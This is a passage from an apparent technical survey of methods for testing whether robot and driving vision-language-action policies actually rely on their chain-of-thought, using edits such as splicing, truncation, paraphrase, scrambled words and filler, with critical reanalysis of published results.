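The same number of edits can affect more steps in one policy than in another. In ECoT, humans corrected the chain once per episode, and each correction lasted five steps. CoTinyVLA, a small policy that Trinh and colleagues discuss for comparison, follows one written plan for the whole episode, so an edit to that plan lasts until the episode ends.

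The phrase "at every query" also needs a precise definition. Karnik and colleagues changed one type of claim at a time, such as whether the robot was holding an object, and left the chain unchanged at queries where it contained no such claim. A small effect on task success could be partly due to how few chains were edited.

Trinh and colleagues applied their object swap to every new chain, but each object kept the same replacement only while the chains mentioned the same objects in the same order. In principle, "stove" could be replaced with "cream cheese box" at one query and "milk carton" at another. A robot that followed both chains faithfully might reach neither object, and the success rate would not distinguish this failure from any other.

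### Fixed text or text that follows the scene

The simplest edit inserts the same sentence throughout the episode. This makes the experiment easy to repeat, but the sentence can go out of date. "Move to the potato" makes sense until the gripper is holding the potato. After that, it may interfere with the rest of the task even if the policy uses its reasoning well.

Trinh and colleagues avoided this when they paired a wrong instruction with a correct chain. At every query, they had DeepThinkVLA write a chain from the current image and the original instruction, then computed the actions from that chain and the wrong instruction, so the text stayed up to date as the objects moved. But the text also differs between episodes, so the experimenter has to save the chains to know what the policy received.

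*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) includes two kinds of test. One edits the reasoning text. The other removes from the image an object that the reasoning had picked out, lets the policy write a new chain, and compares the new reasoning and trajectory with the old ones. Only the first test isolates the text's effect on the trajectory, because the second also changes the image.

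### Matching the policy's own style

An inserted chain should resemble what the policy normally writes, or the policy may react to its length or format. Alpamayo writes one sentence, so *VLADriveBench* inserted single sentences such as "Stop for the stationary car in the lane because it is blocking the lane." A chain for ORION needs three answers, the second of which gives objects' positions as coordinates on a map of the road. Length needs particular care with ORION because its predicted path generally became shorter as *VLADriveBench* inserted more copies of one meaningless word.

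Copying a policy's style can also copy its errors. The text meant to make ORION accelerate describes a car 30 m ahead, similar to a nonexistent car that often appears in ORION's output. It also gives the current speed as 7.53 m/s, which would be wrong at most moments of a drive. Because the edit contains these details as well as a command to accelerate, a surprising response to it is harder to interpret.

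### Keeping the random noise the same

Starting both runs from the same noise makes an edit's effect on Alpamayo's path easier to see. Suppose X and Y are the distances the decoder predicts with the edited and original chains. The variance of their difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y)$$

If each run has separate noise, the covariance is zero. If the runs share the same noise, both paths tend to be long or short together, so the covariance is positive and the difference varies less. For example, if each distance has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.71 m with separate noise, but only 0.16 m if shared noise gives a correlation of 0.95. An average effect of 0.3 m would be hard to see with separate noise but fairly clear with shared noise.

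The experimenter should reset the random number generator just before the action decoder runs. Writing a chain may use random numbers, so without the reset, two runs that start with the same seed could reach the decoder with different noise. The test also needs several seeds, because a result from one seed might be peculiar to that noise. *VLADriveBench* used seven seeds on one empty road, with 38 driving steps each.

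In a closed-loop test, matching the seeds helps less over time. Once the first edited action changes what the camera sees, the two runs differ in their images as well as their chains. DeepThinkVLA's usual setup has no seeded noise, so repeating an episode adds no information, and the experimenter has to vary the starting positions instead.

### Reasoning that is not text

These splices require written reasoning, and some policies produce none at run time. The policy in *CoT-VLA* (2025) predicts an image of the scene several frames ahead, then generates actions to reach it. An experimenter could replace that image with one showing the gripper at the potato. In *ForeAct* (2026), a planner gives the policy both a predicted image and a written subtask, so the experimenter could change either one or change both to match a new target.

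Other policies reason in latent vectors, which are lists of numbers inside the network. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) starts from written reasoning and gradually replaces it with such vectors during training. An experimenter can remove the vectors, replace them with uninformative ones or transplant them from another run, but can't edit them by hand the way one can change "carrot" to "potato" in written reasoning.

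Researchers have tried all three on language and vision-language models:

- **Removal.** Some of the models in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) lost much of their accuracy on arithmetic without their latent vectors, while another improved. The paper also cautions that unchanged accuracy would not prove the vectors had no influence when present, because a network may have several ways to reach the same answer. The same is true of deleting a written chain.
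- **Replacement.** *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) replaced latent vectors with noise of the same mean and spread, and accuracy barely changed. Matching the noise in this way is like matching an edited chain to a policy's usual style. Setting the vectors close to zero did cause a sharp drop in one model, but that model had started repeating itself. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four designs and always found at least one uninformative replacement that kept accuracy about the same.
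- **Transplants.** *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) moved all the latent vectors from one problem into another and checked whether the answer shifted toward that of the first problem. It often did, more so than when the researchers transplanted written reasoning. This comes closest to changing the target in a robot's chain, because it predicts the direction of the effect.

Work on robot policies has relied on weaker evidence. *Think Less, Act Early* (2026) found that a policy's latent vectors encode geometry and task progress, and compared the policy with a version without latent reasoning. Finding information in the vectors doesn't show that the actions depend on it.

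In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) compared their policy, which uses latent "thoughts", with a separate version trained without them. They tested both on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the layouts and goals of LIBERO tasks. When objects were in new positions, the full policy succeeded 39.3% of the time and the version without thoughts 32.5%. They did not replace, remove or transplant the thoughts at run time either, so, as with written reasoning, the gain could come from training alone.

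Their training method does include something like a transplant. A second copy of the policy, whose weights are a running average of the first copy's, predicts the recorded actions using the first copy's thoughts. But both copies also receive the same image and instruction, so the second could predict the actions well while making little use of the thoughts.

Wu and colleagues also plotted the thoughts during real tasks. When a pair of green socks moved from the left of the table to the right mid-task, the thoughts shifted toward the pattern for socks on the right. The new image could have changed the thoughts and the arm's motion separately, and Wu and colleagues describe similar plots as "diagnostic rather than mechanistic proofs".

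Some of their recordings would suit a direct test. In one pair, the robot starts from the same scene but is told to move a different bowl to the same plate in each run. An experimenter could insert the thoughts from one run into the other, keep the image and instruction fixed, and see which bowl the arm reaches for.

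## Cutting the chain short or leaving it out

The simplest edit to a written chain is to delete some of it, because the experimenter doesn't have to choose replacement text. The experimenter can also find out how much of the chain the policy needs to produce its usual motion.

### Early answering on a robot

The early-answering test that Lanham and colleagues ran on text models suits a robot policy with labelled fields. Suppose a policy writes ECoT's six fields in order: task, plan, subtask, movement phrase, gripper position and object boxes. For each recorded observation, the experimenter lets the policy write its full chain and then runs seven splices, k = 0 to 6. Splice k keeps the first k fields, deletes the rest, and adds the marker that normally comes just before the action. Without this marker, the policy would write the missing fields itself. The splice with k = 6 keeps all six fields,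 so it is the self-splice control.

The experimenter also has to define when two motions agree. On the table with the carrot and the potato, where the instruction is "put a vegetable on the plate", two action chunks could count as agreeing if they move the gripper toward the same vegetable. If A_k is the chunk produced after the first k fields, and N is the number of recorded observations, the agreement is

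$$G(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,A_k^{(i)} \text{ and } A_6^{(i)} \text{ head for the same vegetable}\,\right]$$

The bracket is 1 when the two chunks agree and 0 otherwise. To study finer movements, the experimenter could count two chunks as agreeing when they end within a set distance of each other, such as one centimetre.

The table gives made-up results for three policies, which the experimenter would plot as three curves of G(k) against k.

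| Fields kept (k) | Last field kept | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| 1 | Task | 93% | 55% | 50% |
| 2 | Plan | 94% | 54% | 52% |
| 3 | Subtask | 94% | 58% | 51% |
| 4 | Movement phrase | 96% | 92% | 54% |
| 5 | Gripper position | 98% | 95% | 53% |
| 6 | Object boxes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With no reasoning text, all three policies pick the same vegetable as before about half the time, as expected by chance. Policy A's curve rises at the first field and then levels off. That field restates the task as "put the carrot on the plate", which is enough to choose the target, and the remaining fields rarely change that choice. If the instruction had named the carrot, the curve might have started near 100%, which would suggest that the policy could choose its target without any reasoning text.

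Even when the plateau comes early, later fields may still influence the actions. Policy A might still turn right if someone changed its movement phrase to "move right". Cutting the chain tests whether the policy needs a field once it has the earlier ones, while inserting a wrong value tests whether it responds to that field. The results of cutting also depend on the order of the fields. The task and subtask fields both name the carrot, but the effect is attributed to the task field because it comes first.

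Policy B's curve jumps at the movement phrase, which suggests that the policy takes its direction from "move left" and makes little use of the word "carrot". Policy C's curve jumps only when the chain is complete. The policy may rely on the object boxes, or it may only work properly when every field is present.

### When a short chain is unfamiliar

ECoT's training examples always contain a full chain, so a chain cut off after the subtask is unfamiliar input. If the policy moves badly when given one, the cause may be that unfamiliarity rather than the missing information.

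This problem affects low agreement more than high agreement. If a policy makes the same movement after one field as after six, it did not need the other five, even though the shortened input was unfamiliar. But if the movement changes, we can't tell whether the policy needed the missing text or was disrupted by its absence. Policy B's jump is more convincing than Policy C's because agreement rises from 58% to 92% at the fourth field, when the chain is still incomplete, and unfamiliarity alone would not easily explain that.

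One solution is to leave the reasoning out of some training examples at random, a method called reasoning dropout. If p is the share of examples without reasoning, the training loss for each example is

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\log P(A \mid V, L) & \text{with probability } p \\ -\log P(R \mid V, L) - \log P(A \mid V, L, R) & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

The same network learns both cases, so an experimenter can turn the reasoning off at run time without giving the policy an unfamiliar input. This training covers only the two ends of the curve, k = 0 and k = 6. To cover the points in between, it would also have to include chains that stop after one field, two fields and so on.

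Reasoning dropout is limited as a test because it changes the policy. A network regularly trained without reasoning text may learn to rely on it less. A policy trained only on full chains might therefore depend on its text more than the result suggests.

### Reasoning that helps only during training

Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, used reasoning dropout to investigate why written reasoning improves robot policies. They had a practical motive, since ECoT chose only about 1 to 1.2 actions per second even on a fast processor with optimised software, while similar policies without reasoning managed 3 to 4. They considered three explanations:

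- **Better representations.** Learning to write about objects and movements may teach the network to extract more useful features from the image.
- **An easier path through training.** The network may first learn to turn a phrase such as "move left" into motion, and then work up to choosing the motion from the image.
- **More computation.** Extra tokens give the network more processing steps before it acts, whatever the tokens are.

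They trained a separate kind of policy to isolate each explanation. In pre-training, the network learned to write reasoning and then to act. In co-training, it learned both at once but from separate examples, so it never had the reasoning as input when predicting an action. In scaffolding, it learned to predict actions with the reasoning as input but did not learn to write the reasoning. In reasoning dropout, it learned both to write the reasoning and to act with it as input. Other policies received 100, 200 or 300 empty "thinking tokens" in place of reasoning, both in training and at run time.

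The team tested these policies on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, in three versions: standard, with the objects moved, and with the objects moved and extra ones added. Each policy ran 13,500 episodes. The team then tested four of the policies on a real robot, running 111 trials per policy on tasks based on the Bridge V2 dataset.

| Policy | Text at run time | LIBERO-90 success | Real-robot success |
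|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VLA | None | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Co-training | None | 69.3% | Not tested |
| Scaffolding | None | 70.3% | Not tested |
| Pre-training | None | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Reasoning dropout | None | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Full ECoT | Full chain | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Thinking tokens (100, 200, 300) | Empty tokens | 63.9%, 63.7%, 63.4% | Not tested |

The standard errors are about 0.4 percentage points on LIBERO-90 and 4.0 to 4.7 points on the real robot.

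On LIBERO-90, learning to write the text without acting on it added 1.9 points to the standard policy's success rate. Acting with the text in view without learning to write it, called scaffolding, added 2.9. The dropout policy did both in training and gained 9.0 points, even though it wrote nothing at run time. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to write reasoning improves the network's representations, and that having the text in view during training helps the network use them to act. Scaffolding's small gain is only weak evidence that the text makes training easier.

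The thinking tokens lowered success by 3.5 to 4.0 points. These policies had trained with the tokens, so unfamiliar input can't explain the loss. It might if an experimenter inserted repeated-token filler only at run time. The result is evidence against the third explanation, at least for this experiment's network of about 1 billion parameters.

We can use the same figures to separate what reasoning adds during training from what it adds at run time. If S is the success rate, then

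$$S_{\text{ECoT}} - S_{\text{standard}} = (S_{\text{dropout}} - S_{\text{standard}}) + (S_{\text{ECoT}} - S_{\text{dropout}})$$

The first term on the right is the gain that remains when the policy writes nothing, and the second is the gain from writing the chain at run time. On LIBERO-90, the total gain of 9.2 points splits into 9.0 and 0.2. On the real robot, the total of 27.0 points splits into 9.9 and 17.1. If the trials are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the run-time gain is about −0.8 to 1.2 points on LIBERO-90 and 5 to 29 points on the real robot.

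This split is cleanest if full ECoT and the dropout policy share the same weights, which they probably do. Chen and colleagues describe the two conditions as reasoning enabled and reasoning disabled, and their total of 121,500 simulated episodes is exactly enough for one set of runs per result in the table. If they trained the two policies separately, the run-time part would also include any difference between the two training runs.

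Chen and colleagues suggest that LIBERO-90 is narrow enough for the network to memorise the content of the reasoning. Within a task, the plan, subtasks and object names hardly vary. This fits the information limit described earlier, since a chain almost fixed by the image and the instruction can add little to them.

On the real robot, the dropout policy picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle more often than full ECoT. It succeeded in 25.0% of trials when the target location was high up, compared with 58.3% for full ECoT, and in 22.2% when the robot had to reach for ketchup, a wrench or a mallet, compared with 66.7%. But it did better when the robot had to place one vegetable to the left or right of another, succeeding in 100% of trials compared with 75.0%. Each result comes from only a few trials, so the overall difference is more reliable than the pattern across tasks.

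A policy trained with reasoning can therefore outperform one trained without it, even if the reasoning it writes at run time has almost no effect on its success. The improvement doesn't mean that people can rely on the chain to check what the robot will do.

### DeepThinkVLA with its chain masked

Yin and colleagues also removed a policy's text at run time and drew a stronger conclusion. They argue that reasoning needs "causal alignment", a causal link between the chain and task success, and that reinforcement learning creates this link by rewarding the policy for completing the task.

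The first ablation tested DeepThinkVLA on ordinary LIBERO tasks. The masked condition replaced the reasoning chain with an empty pair of markers, and the random condition replaced it with a fixed number of meaningless tokens. DeepThinkVLA succeeded 96.8% of the time with its own chain, 96.5% with the masked chain and 85.1% with random tokens. Masking also made the policy about eight times faster.

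Most of the drop in success from random tokens came on LIBERO-Goal, where the rate fell from 96.8% to 60.2%. On LIBERO-Object it fell only from 99.0% to 97.8%. This fits LIBERO-Goal's dependence on language, but the masked policy still scored 96.0% there, so it could get the goal from the instruction alone. The random tokens must have interfered with something the policy could do without a chain.

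Yin and colleagues explain this by proposing two channels, with the policy using a coherent chain when it has one and falling back on the image and its training when the chain is empty. This would explain the results, but so would the simpler possibility that meaningless text disturbs the network and an empty pair of markers doesn't. Giving the policy a wrong but well-formed chain would better test whether it uses the text's meaning.

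Because the ordinary tasks left little room for improvement, the team tested a harder condition called Joint-Limit. It changes the arm's dynamics, so the robot has to reach the same subgoals by different trajectories. They compared two versions of DeepThinkVLA, from before and after reinforcement learning, against π0-FAST, a policy that writes no reasoning. DeepThinkVLA's training started from π0-FAST's weights.

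| Policy | Chain at run time | Normal dynamics | Joint-Limit | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | None | 85.5% | 53.9% | 31.6 pp |
| DeepThinkVLA, supervised training only | Written | 96.8% | 64.8% | 32.0 pp |
| DeepThinkVLA, supervised training only | Masked | 96.4% | 60.5% | 35.9 pp |
| DeepThinkVLA, after reinforcement learning | Written | 97.0% | 72.6% | 24.4 pp |
| DeepThinkVLA, after reinforcement learning | Masked | 96.5% | 68.8% | 27.7 pp |

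After supervised training, DeepThinkVLA lost about as much as a policy with no reasoning, so Yin and colleagues call its chain "fake reasoning". After reinforcement learning, the model lost only 24.4 points. Masking the chain increased the loss by 3.3 points, to 27.7, which they take as a sign that reinforcement learning had connected the text to the actions.

The first step is weak because two policies can lose the same number of points for different reasons, and these two also generate their actions differently. Masking the supervised policy's chain tests its role directly. Doing so widened that policy's loss by 3.9 points, slightly more than the 3.3 points after reinforcement learning. By this measure, the supervised policy's "fake" reasoning mattered at least as much as the aligned reasoning.

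The Joint-Limit success rates support the same conclusion. Reinforcement learning raised success by 7.8 points when the policy wrote its chain and by 8.3 points when the chain was masked. Almost all of the improvement therefore appeared without any text at run time. Reinforcement learning may have made the policy better at recovering from bad movements, regardless of the text.

The 3.3-point effect is also small compared with its likely uncertainty. Yin and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these results and do not state the number of trials. Their main LIBERO results use 50 trials per task, or 500 per suite. The Joint-Limit scores for each suite are all multiples of 0.2%, which is consistent with 500 trials. If they ran 500 independent trials per suite, the 95% confidence interval for the 3.3 points would be roughly 0.3 to 6.3. Running the same starting positions with and without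 the chain could narrow this range, but only if the researchers compared the results episode by episode.

Another problem with the figure of 27.7 is that it depends on the masked policy's scores under normal dynamics. The four suite scores listed there for the policy after reinforcement learning also appear in another table, next to the full-chain scores of the supervised policy. This could be a coincidence or a mislabelled row. The direct comparison under Joint-Limit, 72.6% against 68.8%, doesn't depend on those scores.

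These results suggest that an empty chain makes DeepThinkVLA somewhat less successful when the dynamics change. They don't show that reinforcement learning made the policy depend on the chain, or that the policy did worse because it lacked the meaning of the text. Its supervised training used complete chains, so it may have done worse because an empty one was unfamiliar. The empty chain did almost no harm under normal dynamics, but it could do more when the arm is already behaving in an unfamiliar way.

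Joint-Limit may also be a poor test for detecting a large effect, because DeepThinkVLA's chains mostly state the next subgoal, and the subgoals don't change when the joints move differently. A sentence such as "the butter needs to be moved into the basket" may help the robot try again after dropping the butter, which happened in one of the team's examples, but it contains no information about the new dynamics.

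Yin and colleagues also trained a version of DeepThinkVLA without reasoning, using the same action decoder and reinforcement learning. It scored 93.8% on the ordinary LIBERO tasks, compared with 97.0% for the full policy, and they attribute the 3.2-point difference to the explicit reasoning. The full policy still scored 96.5% with its chain masked, so about 2.7 of those points remain without the text, and only about 0.5 come from the text at run time. Similarly, nearly all the benefit on LIBERO-90 came from training.

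Training on reasoning does not always help, either. When the team added the same kind of reasoning to π0-FAST, which generates its actions one token at a time, average success fell from 85.5% to 81.3%, and success on LIBERO-Goal fell from 88.6% to 74.6%. Yin and colleagues attribute the drop to interference between language and actions when a model generates both one token at a time. ECoT also generates both this way but gained from reasoning, so the interference probably depends on the model and the data as well as the method.

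### An empty plan in CoTinyVLA

Deleting the text can do far more damage in other policies. *CoTinyVLA* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy with 0.9 billion parameters that writes two kinds of reasoning. At the start of each episode, it writes one plan that lists the subgoals in order. Before each chunk of eight actions, it writes a shorter text with fields for the current phase, the state of the gripper and the next movement. A much larger model wrote the reasoning in the policy's training data.

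When the researchers replaced the plan with an empty or contradictory one at run time, the success rate fell by 40 to 45 points. They compared each edited run with a normal run of the same trained policy, so differences between training runs can't explain the fall.

Retraining without the plan gave a very different result. The LIBERO-Plus benchmark changes LIBERO tasks in ways such as moving the camera or rewording the instruction. On its Spatial suite, a policy with both kinds of reasoning succeeded 87.6% of the time. Training without the plan lowered this by only 1.3 points, training without the shorter text by 2.2, and training without either by 3.4. With 2,402 tasks per policy and one training run per version, the 1.3-point loss could easily be chance.

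So CoTinyVLA depends heavily on a plan that a similar policy could do without. It apparently learned to get from the plan some of what a policy trained without plans gets from the images and the instruction, and it could not switch to those sources when the plan was removed. A large drop in performance after deletion shows that this policy needs the text in its usual place, but it doesn't show that reasoning made the policy much better.

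The plan may matter so much partly because the phase field refers to its numbered steps, as in "step 3 (lift black bowl)". If the plan is empty, the policy has no list to refer to, and the phases it writes may also be wrong. The drop in performance would then include the plan's effect on the later text as well as any direct effect on the actions. An experimenter could check this by emptying the plan and inserting the shorter texts from a normal run, as long as they still matched what the robot was doing.

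Lee and colleagues conclude that the plan influences the policy's actions, and a fall of 40 points or more is strong evidence that it does. It is less clear what the policy uses from the plan. Every training example contained a plan, so an empty one is unfamiliar. A contradictory plan is closer in form to the training plans, but the success rate doesn't show whether the arm carried out that plan or simply failed.

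## Paraphrase, scrambled words and filler

Deleting a robot's plan removes its meaning, words and length together. If the robot then fails, as CoTinyVLA often did with an empty plan, we can't tell which of these it needed. Three other edits help us find out. A paraphrase keeps the meaning but changes the wording. Scrambling keeps the words but randomizes their order, which destroys most of the meaning. Filler, such as a row of dots or one repeated word, keeps only the length.

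If the meaning of the text drives the motion, a paraphrase should leave the motion about the same, and changing the meaning should send the robot somewhere else. Scrambled words and filler should remove the text's influence, so that only the image and the instruction determine the motion.

### What each result would mean

Suppose the carrot is on the left, the potato is on the right, and the instruction is "put a vegetable on the plate". The policy writes "Take the carrot and leave the potato", and the arm moves left. The table shows where the arm should go after each edit for five imaginary policies that use their text in different ways.

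| How the policy uses its text | Paraphrase: "Pick up the carrot, not the potato" | Scrambled: "potato the and carrot take leave the" | Filler: seven dots | New meaning: "Take the potato and leave the carrot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It uses the meaning | Left | Either way | Either way | Right |
| It uses the words but not their order | Left, if the important words remain | Left | Either way | Left |
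| It uses only the length | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| Unfamiliar text disturbs it | Left, if the wording is familiar | Erratic | Erratic | Left |
| It ignores the text | Left | Left | Left | Left |

All five policies can pass the paraphrase test, so passing it means little without the results of the other tests. The experimenter has to vary the number of dots to distinguish a policy that uses only the length of its text from one that ignores the text.

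Scrambling is a weak test of short fields because "left move" is still easy to read as "move left", and a scrambled subtask still contains the name of its target. The last column is a stricter test. Its sentence reorders the original words to reverse the target, so a policy that sends the arm to the new target must be using word order.

Filler can also disturb a policy that was not trained on it, as random tokens apparently did with DeepThinkVLA. Training the policy with the filler avoids this problem, but most experimenters add filler only after training.

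### Paraphrasing lists and positions

Lanham and colleagues paraphrased ordinary sentences, but much of a robot's written reasoning consists of lists and numbers. Each kind of field therefore needs its own way of being paraphrased.

To paraphrase a subtask, the experimenter can change the verb, as in "approach the carrot" for "move to the carrot". Changing the noun is riskier, because "orange vegetable" clearly refers to the carrot only if there is no pumpkin on the table.

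The experimenter can reorder a list of objects, but this keeps the meaning only if the order carried no information during training. If the training chains always listed the target first, moving it to second place could mark a different object as the one to reach for. The experimenter should therefore check the training data before treating a reordered list as a paraphrase.

The only exact paraphrase of a position is the same numbers in another format. The closest alternative is to shift an object's box by no more than the error in the training labels. To estimate that error, the experimenter could run the object detector on several frames in which nothing moves and measure how much the box varies. If its centre varies by about 3 pixels and the carrot is 80 pixels from the gripper, a shift of that size might change the reach by about 4%. A much larger change would suggest that the policy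 is reacting to the particular digits.

The model that writes the paraphrase should not be given the camera image. If the chain mistakenly calls a hammer a screwdriver, a model with the image might correct the mistake, and the paraphrase would become a content edit. Lanham and colleagues withheld the question from their paraphrasing model for a similar reason.

### When the paraphrase is unfamiliar

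A paraphrase such as "head leftward" may be unfamiliar to a policy that learned from fixed templates. If the arm keeps moving left, the policy has handled the new wording well. If it stops or wobbles, the policy may depend on meaning but fail to recognise it in the new wording.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Context VLA* that training on one template teaches a policy to match a string of characters, so its performance collapses when the phrasing changes. Their own policy, VLA-Talker, reads a description of where the gripper and the objects are, as located by other programs, instead of writing its own reasoning. They vary the wording of this description during training.

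They give two descriptions of one scene. The first places the gripper at (128, 96) and a white mug at (170, 140), so the mug is 42 pixels to the right and 44 pixels below. The second places the gripper in the upper centre of the image and the mug to the lower right. The pair teaches the policy to handle varied language but would make a poor paraphrase test, because the second description is less precise. A policy that used the coordinates correctly could reach less accurately without them.

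The first description gives the gripper a depth of 0.71 and the mug a depth of 0.79. The paper's depth values are higher for nearer objects, but the text describes the mug as farther away. The second description keeps "farther" but drops the numbers, which removes the contradiction. An experiment using this pair would therefore change the information as well as the wording.

A safer approach is to build paraphrases from the policy's own writing:

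1. Run the policy many times on the same image and instruction, with random sampling turned on, and save the chains.
2. Group the chains that have the same target, next movement and positions.
3. Within a group, choose a chain whose wording differs from the original.
4. Splice it in, and compare the motion with that of the self-splice control.

If the policy nearly always writes the same text, the experimenter can borrow wording it used for the same subtask in other scenes. A very rigid field may have no familiar alternative, and if so, it is better left out of the paraphrase test.

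The policy's own probabilities can help to check how familiar a text is. For a replacement chain R′ with T tokens, the average log-probability per token is

$$\ell(R') = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(r'_t \mid V, L, r'_{<t})$$

A paraphrase with a much lower score than the original is probably too unfamiliar to be a fair control. The score is harder to interpret for content edits. For example, "Move to the potato" may score poorly because the policy would otherwise have chosen the carrot, even though the phrasing is ordinary.

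### Paraphrase controls in driving

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* includes a direct paraphrase control for reasoning chains. The researchers, at KAIST in South Korea, tested four driving policies: ORION, two versions of Alpamayo, and AutoVLA, which generates text and action tokens in a single sequence. They used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 driving events from PhysicalAI-AV, which is in the Alpamayo models' native input format. They ran each test with three seeds.

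A language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote the paraphrases. The researchers gave it example sentences that the same driving policy had written for other scenes, which should help to keep the wording familiar. For each edit T, they then measured the average distance d between the edited path and the path from the policy's own chain, and subtracted the distance for the paraphrase:

$$\Delta_T = d_T - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

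For the content edits, they had Llama rewrite the decision, negated it with a fixed template, or replaced it with one from another scene. They also deleted the text or replaced it with dots and line breaks of the same length. For scale, they measured how far each path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average change in metres. All columns except the last show the change beyond what a paraphrase caused.

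| Policy and data | Deletion | Filler | Decision from another scene | Rewritten decision | Negated decision | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
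| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Alpamayo 1.5 comes closest to the pattern we would expect if meaning drives the motion. All three content edits moved its path much more than a paraphrase did, while filler moved it only slightly more than a paraphrase. But the largest of these effects was only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. AutoVLA and ORION show nearly the opposite pattern, since deletion and filler had the largest effects. The researchers conclude that these two policies respond mainly to the presence or form of the text.

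That conclusion needs some caution because the content edits covered different amounts of text in each policy. The researchers edited the entire sentence for Alpamayo, only the block that explains the action for AutoVLA, and only the justification that follows the recommended action for ORION. ORION's original recommendation apparently remained in the text, so a policy that faithfully followed that recommendation could have kept the same path.

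Subtracting the paraphrase effect also hides how large each effect was, because the researchers do not report how far the paraphrases alone moved the paths. Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text moved its path only 0.005 m more than paraphrasing it, but both edits could have had almost no effect or a large one. A distance can't be negative, so ORION's value of −0.018 m means that paraphrases moved its path by at least 0.018 m on average.

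Distances also don't show the direction of a change. If a paraphrase makes the path 0.2 m longer and a command to stop makes it 0.2 m shorter, the difference between the two distances is zero, even though the policy responded correctly to the command. A signed measure, such as the change in forward distance, would avoid this problem.

Researchers have tested gibberish, shuffled sentences and padding in the written reasoning of the robot-arm policy DeepThinkVLA, but published work on robot arms appears to have tested paraphrases only of the instruction. Results from paraphrased instructions are at best an indication of how a policy would respond to paraphrased reasoning, since it receives the instruction from outside but writes the reasoning itself. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) cites a study in which neither paraphrased nor nonsensical instructions reduced a policy's success, because it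 carried out the same memorised movement each time. Had the study tested only paraphrases, the policy would have appeared to understand them. The paper also cites a study in which training on seven phrasings per task roughly halved a policy's sensitivity to phrasing.

### The design of VLADriveBench

*VLADriveBench*, a June 2026 paper by researchers at Uber, tests how scrambled words and filler affect a vehicle's path. The researchers tested ORION and two versions of Alpamayo, R1 and 1.5, in the driving simulator CARLA. ORION was trained on CARLA data, while the Alpamayo models were trained on data from real roads.

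The researchers first compared each policy's unedited text with its driving. They built scenes with one important feature each: a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign. Three language models labelled the text by majority vote, and their labels agreed closely with a person's on 200 reasoning chains. The researchers then checked whether the speed change described in the text was compatible with the speed the policy commanded.

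By this measure, ORION looked more faithful. Its text and driving agreed 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scene and the distance to the important feature. Agreement for Alpamayo 1.5 fell to 13% when it was 10 to 20 metres from a car blocking its lane. The researchers attribute such drops to mismatched timing, because Alpamayo braked early and its text still called for braking after the vehicle had almost stopped.

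ORION's text was less reliable in other ways. When a pedestrian stood or walked in its lane, ORION described things that weren't there in 50% to 72% of cases, compared with 17% to 21% for the Alpamayo models. In a manual check of 126 ORION chains, 14.3% had answers that contradicted each other, while Alpamayo's rate was below 0.2%.

For the edit tests, the researchers used two roads without other vehicles or pedestrians. Empty Urban is a straight city street with a traffic light that stays green, and Empty Suburban is a residential road that ends in a T-junction. These roads give the policy little visual reason to brake, so the effect of the text should be easier to see.

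### ORION and the word "depicts"

The researchers wanted a text that would make ORION brake, so they picked a chain it had written just before braking in an ordinary run. They call it "origbrake". The text mentions a stationary car 30 m ahead that may affect braking distance, but surprisingly, its driving decision is to keep the same speed and follow the lane.

The researchers also shuffled the words of origbrake within each of ORION's three answers. Other texts described a pedestrian, an animal or a red light and included an explicit command to stop. For filler, they chose "depicts", a word that appeared in all of ORION's chains on the urban route, and repeated it between 3 and 150 times in each answer.

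The open-loop tests used nine seeds and measured how the text changed the distance ORION planned to cover in 3 seconds. The closed-loop tests used three seeds on the urban route. Negative distances in the table mean a shorter path and therefore a slower vehicle.

| Inserted text | Decision in the text | Change in path, urban (m) | Change in path, suburban (m) | Mean speed in closed loop (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
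| ORION's own chain | Varies | 0 | 0 | 6.45 |
| Origbrake | Keep speed | −0.426 | −0.310 | 5.43 |
| Origbrake, shuffled | None readable | −0.417 | −0.240 | 5.41 |
| Car ahead | Keep speed | +0.217 | +0.089 | 8.13 |
| Pedestrian in the lane | Stop | +0.187 | +0.090 | 8.17 |
| Animal in the lane | Stop | +0.205 | +0.119 | 8.15 |
| Red light | Stop | +0.220 | +0.130 | 8.18 |
| Clear road | Accelerate | +0.172 | +0.124 | 6.35 |
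| "Depicts", 3 times | None | +0.232 | +0.255 | 8.18 |
| "Depicts", 10 times | None | +0.029 | +0.019 | Not reported |
| "Depicts", 100 times | None | −1.220 | −2.440 | 4.17 |
| "Depicts", 150 times | None | −3.716 | −5.318 | 3.53 |

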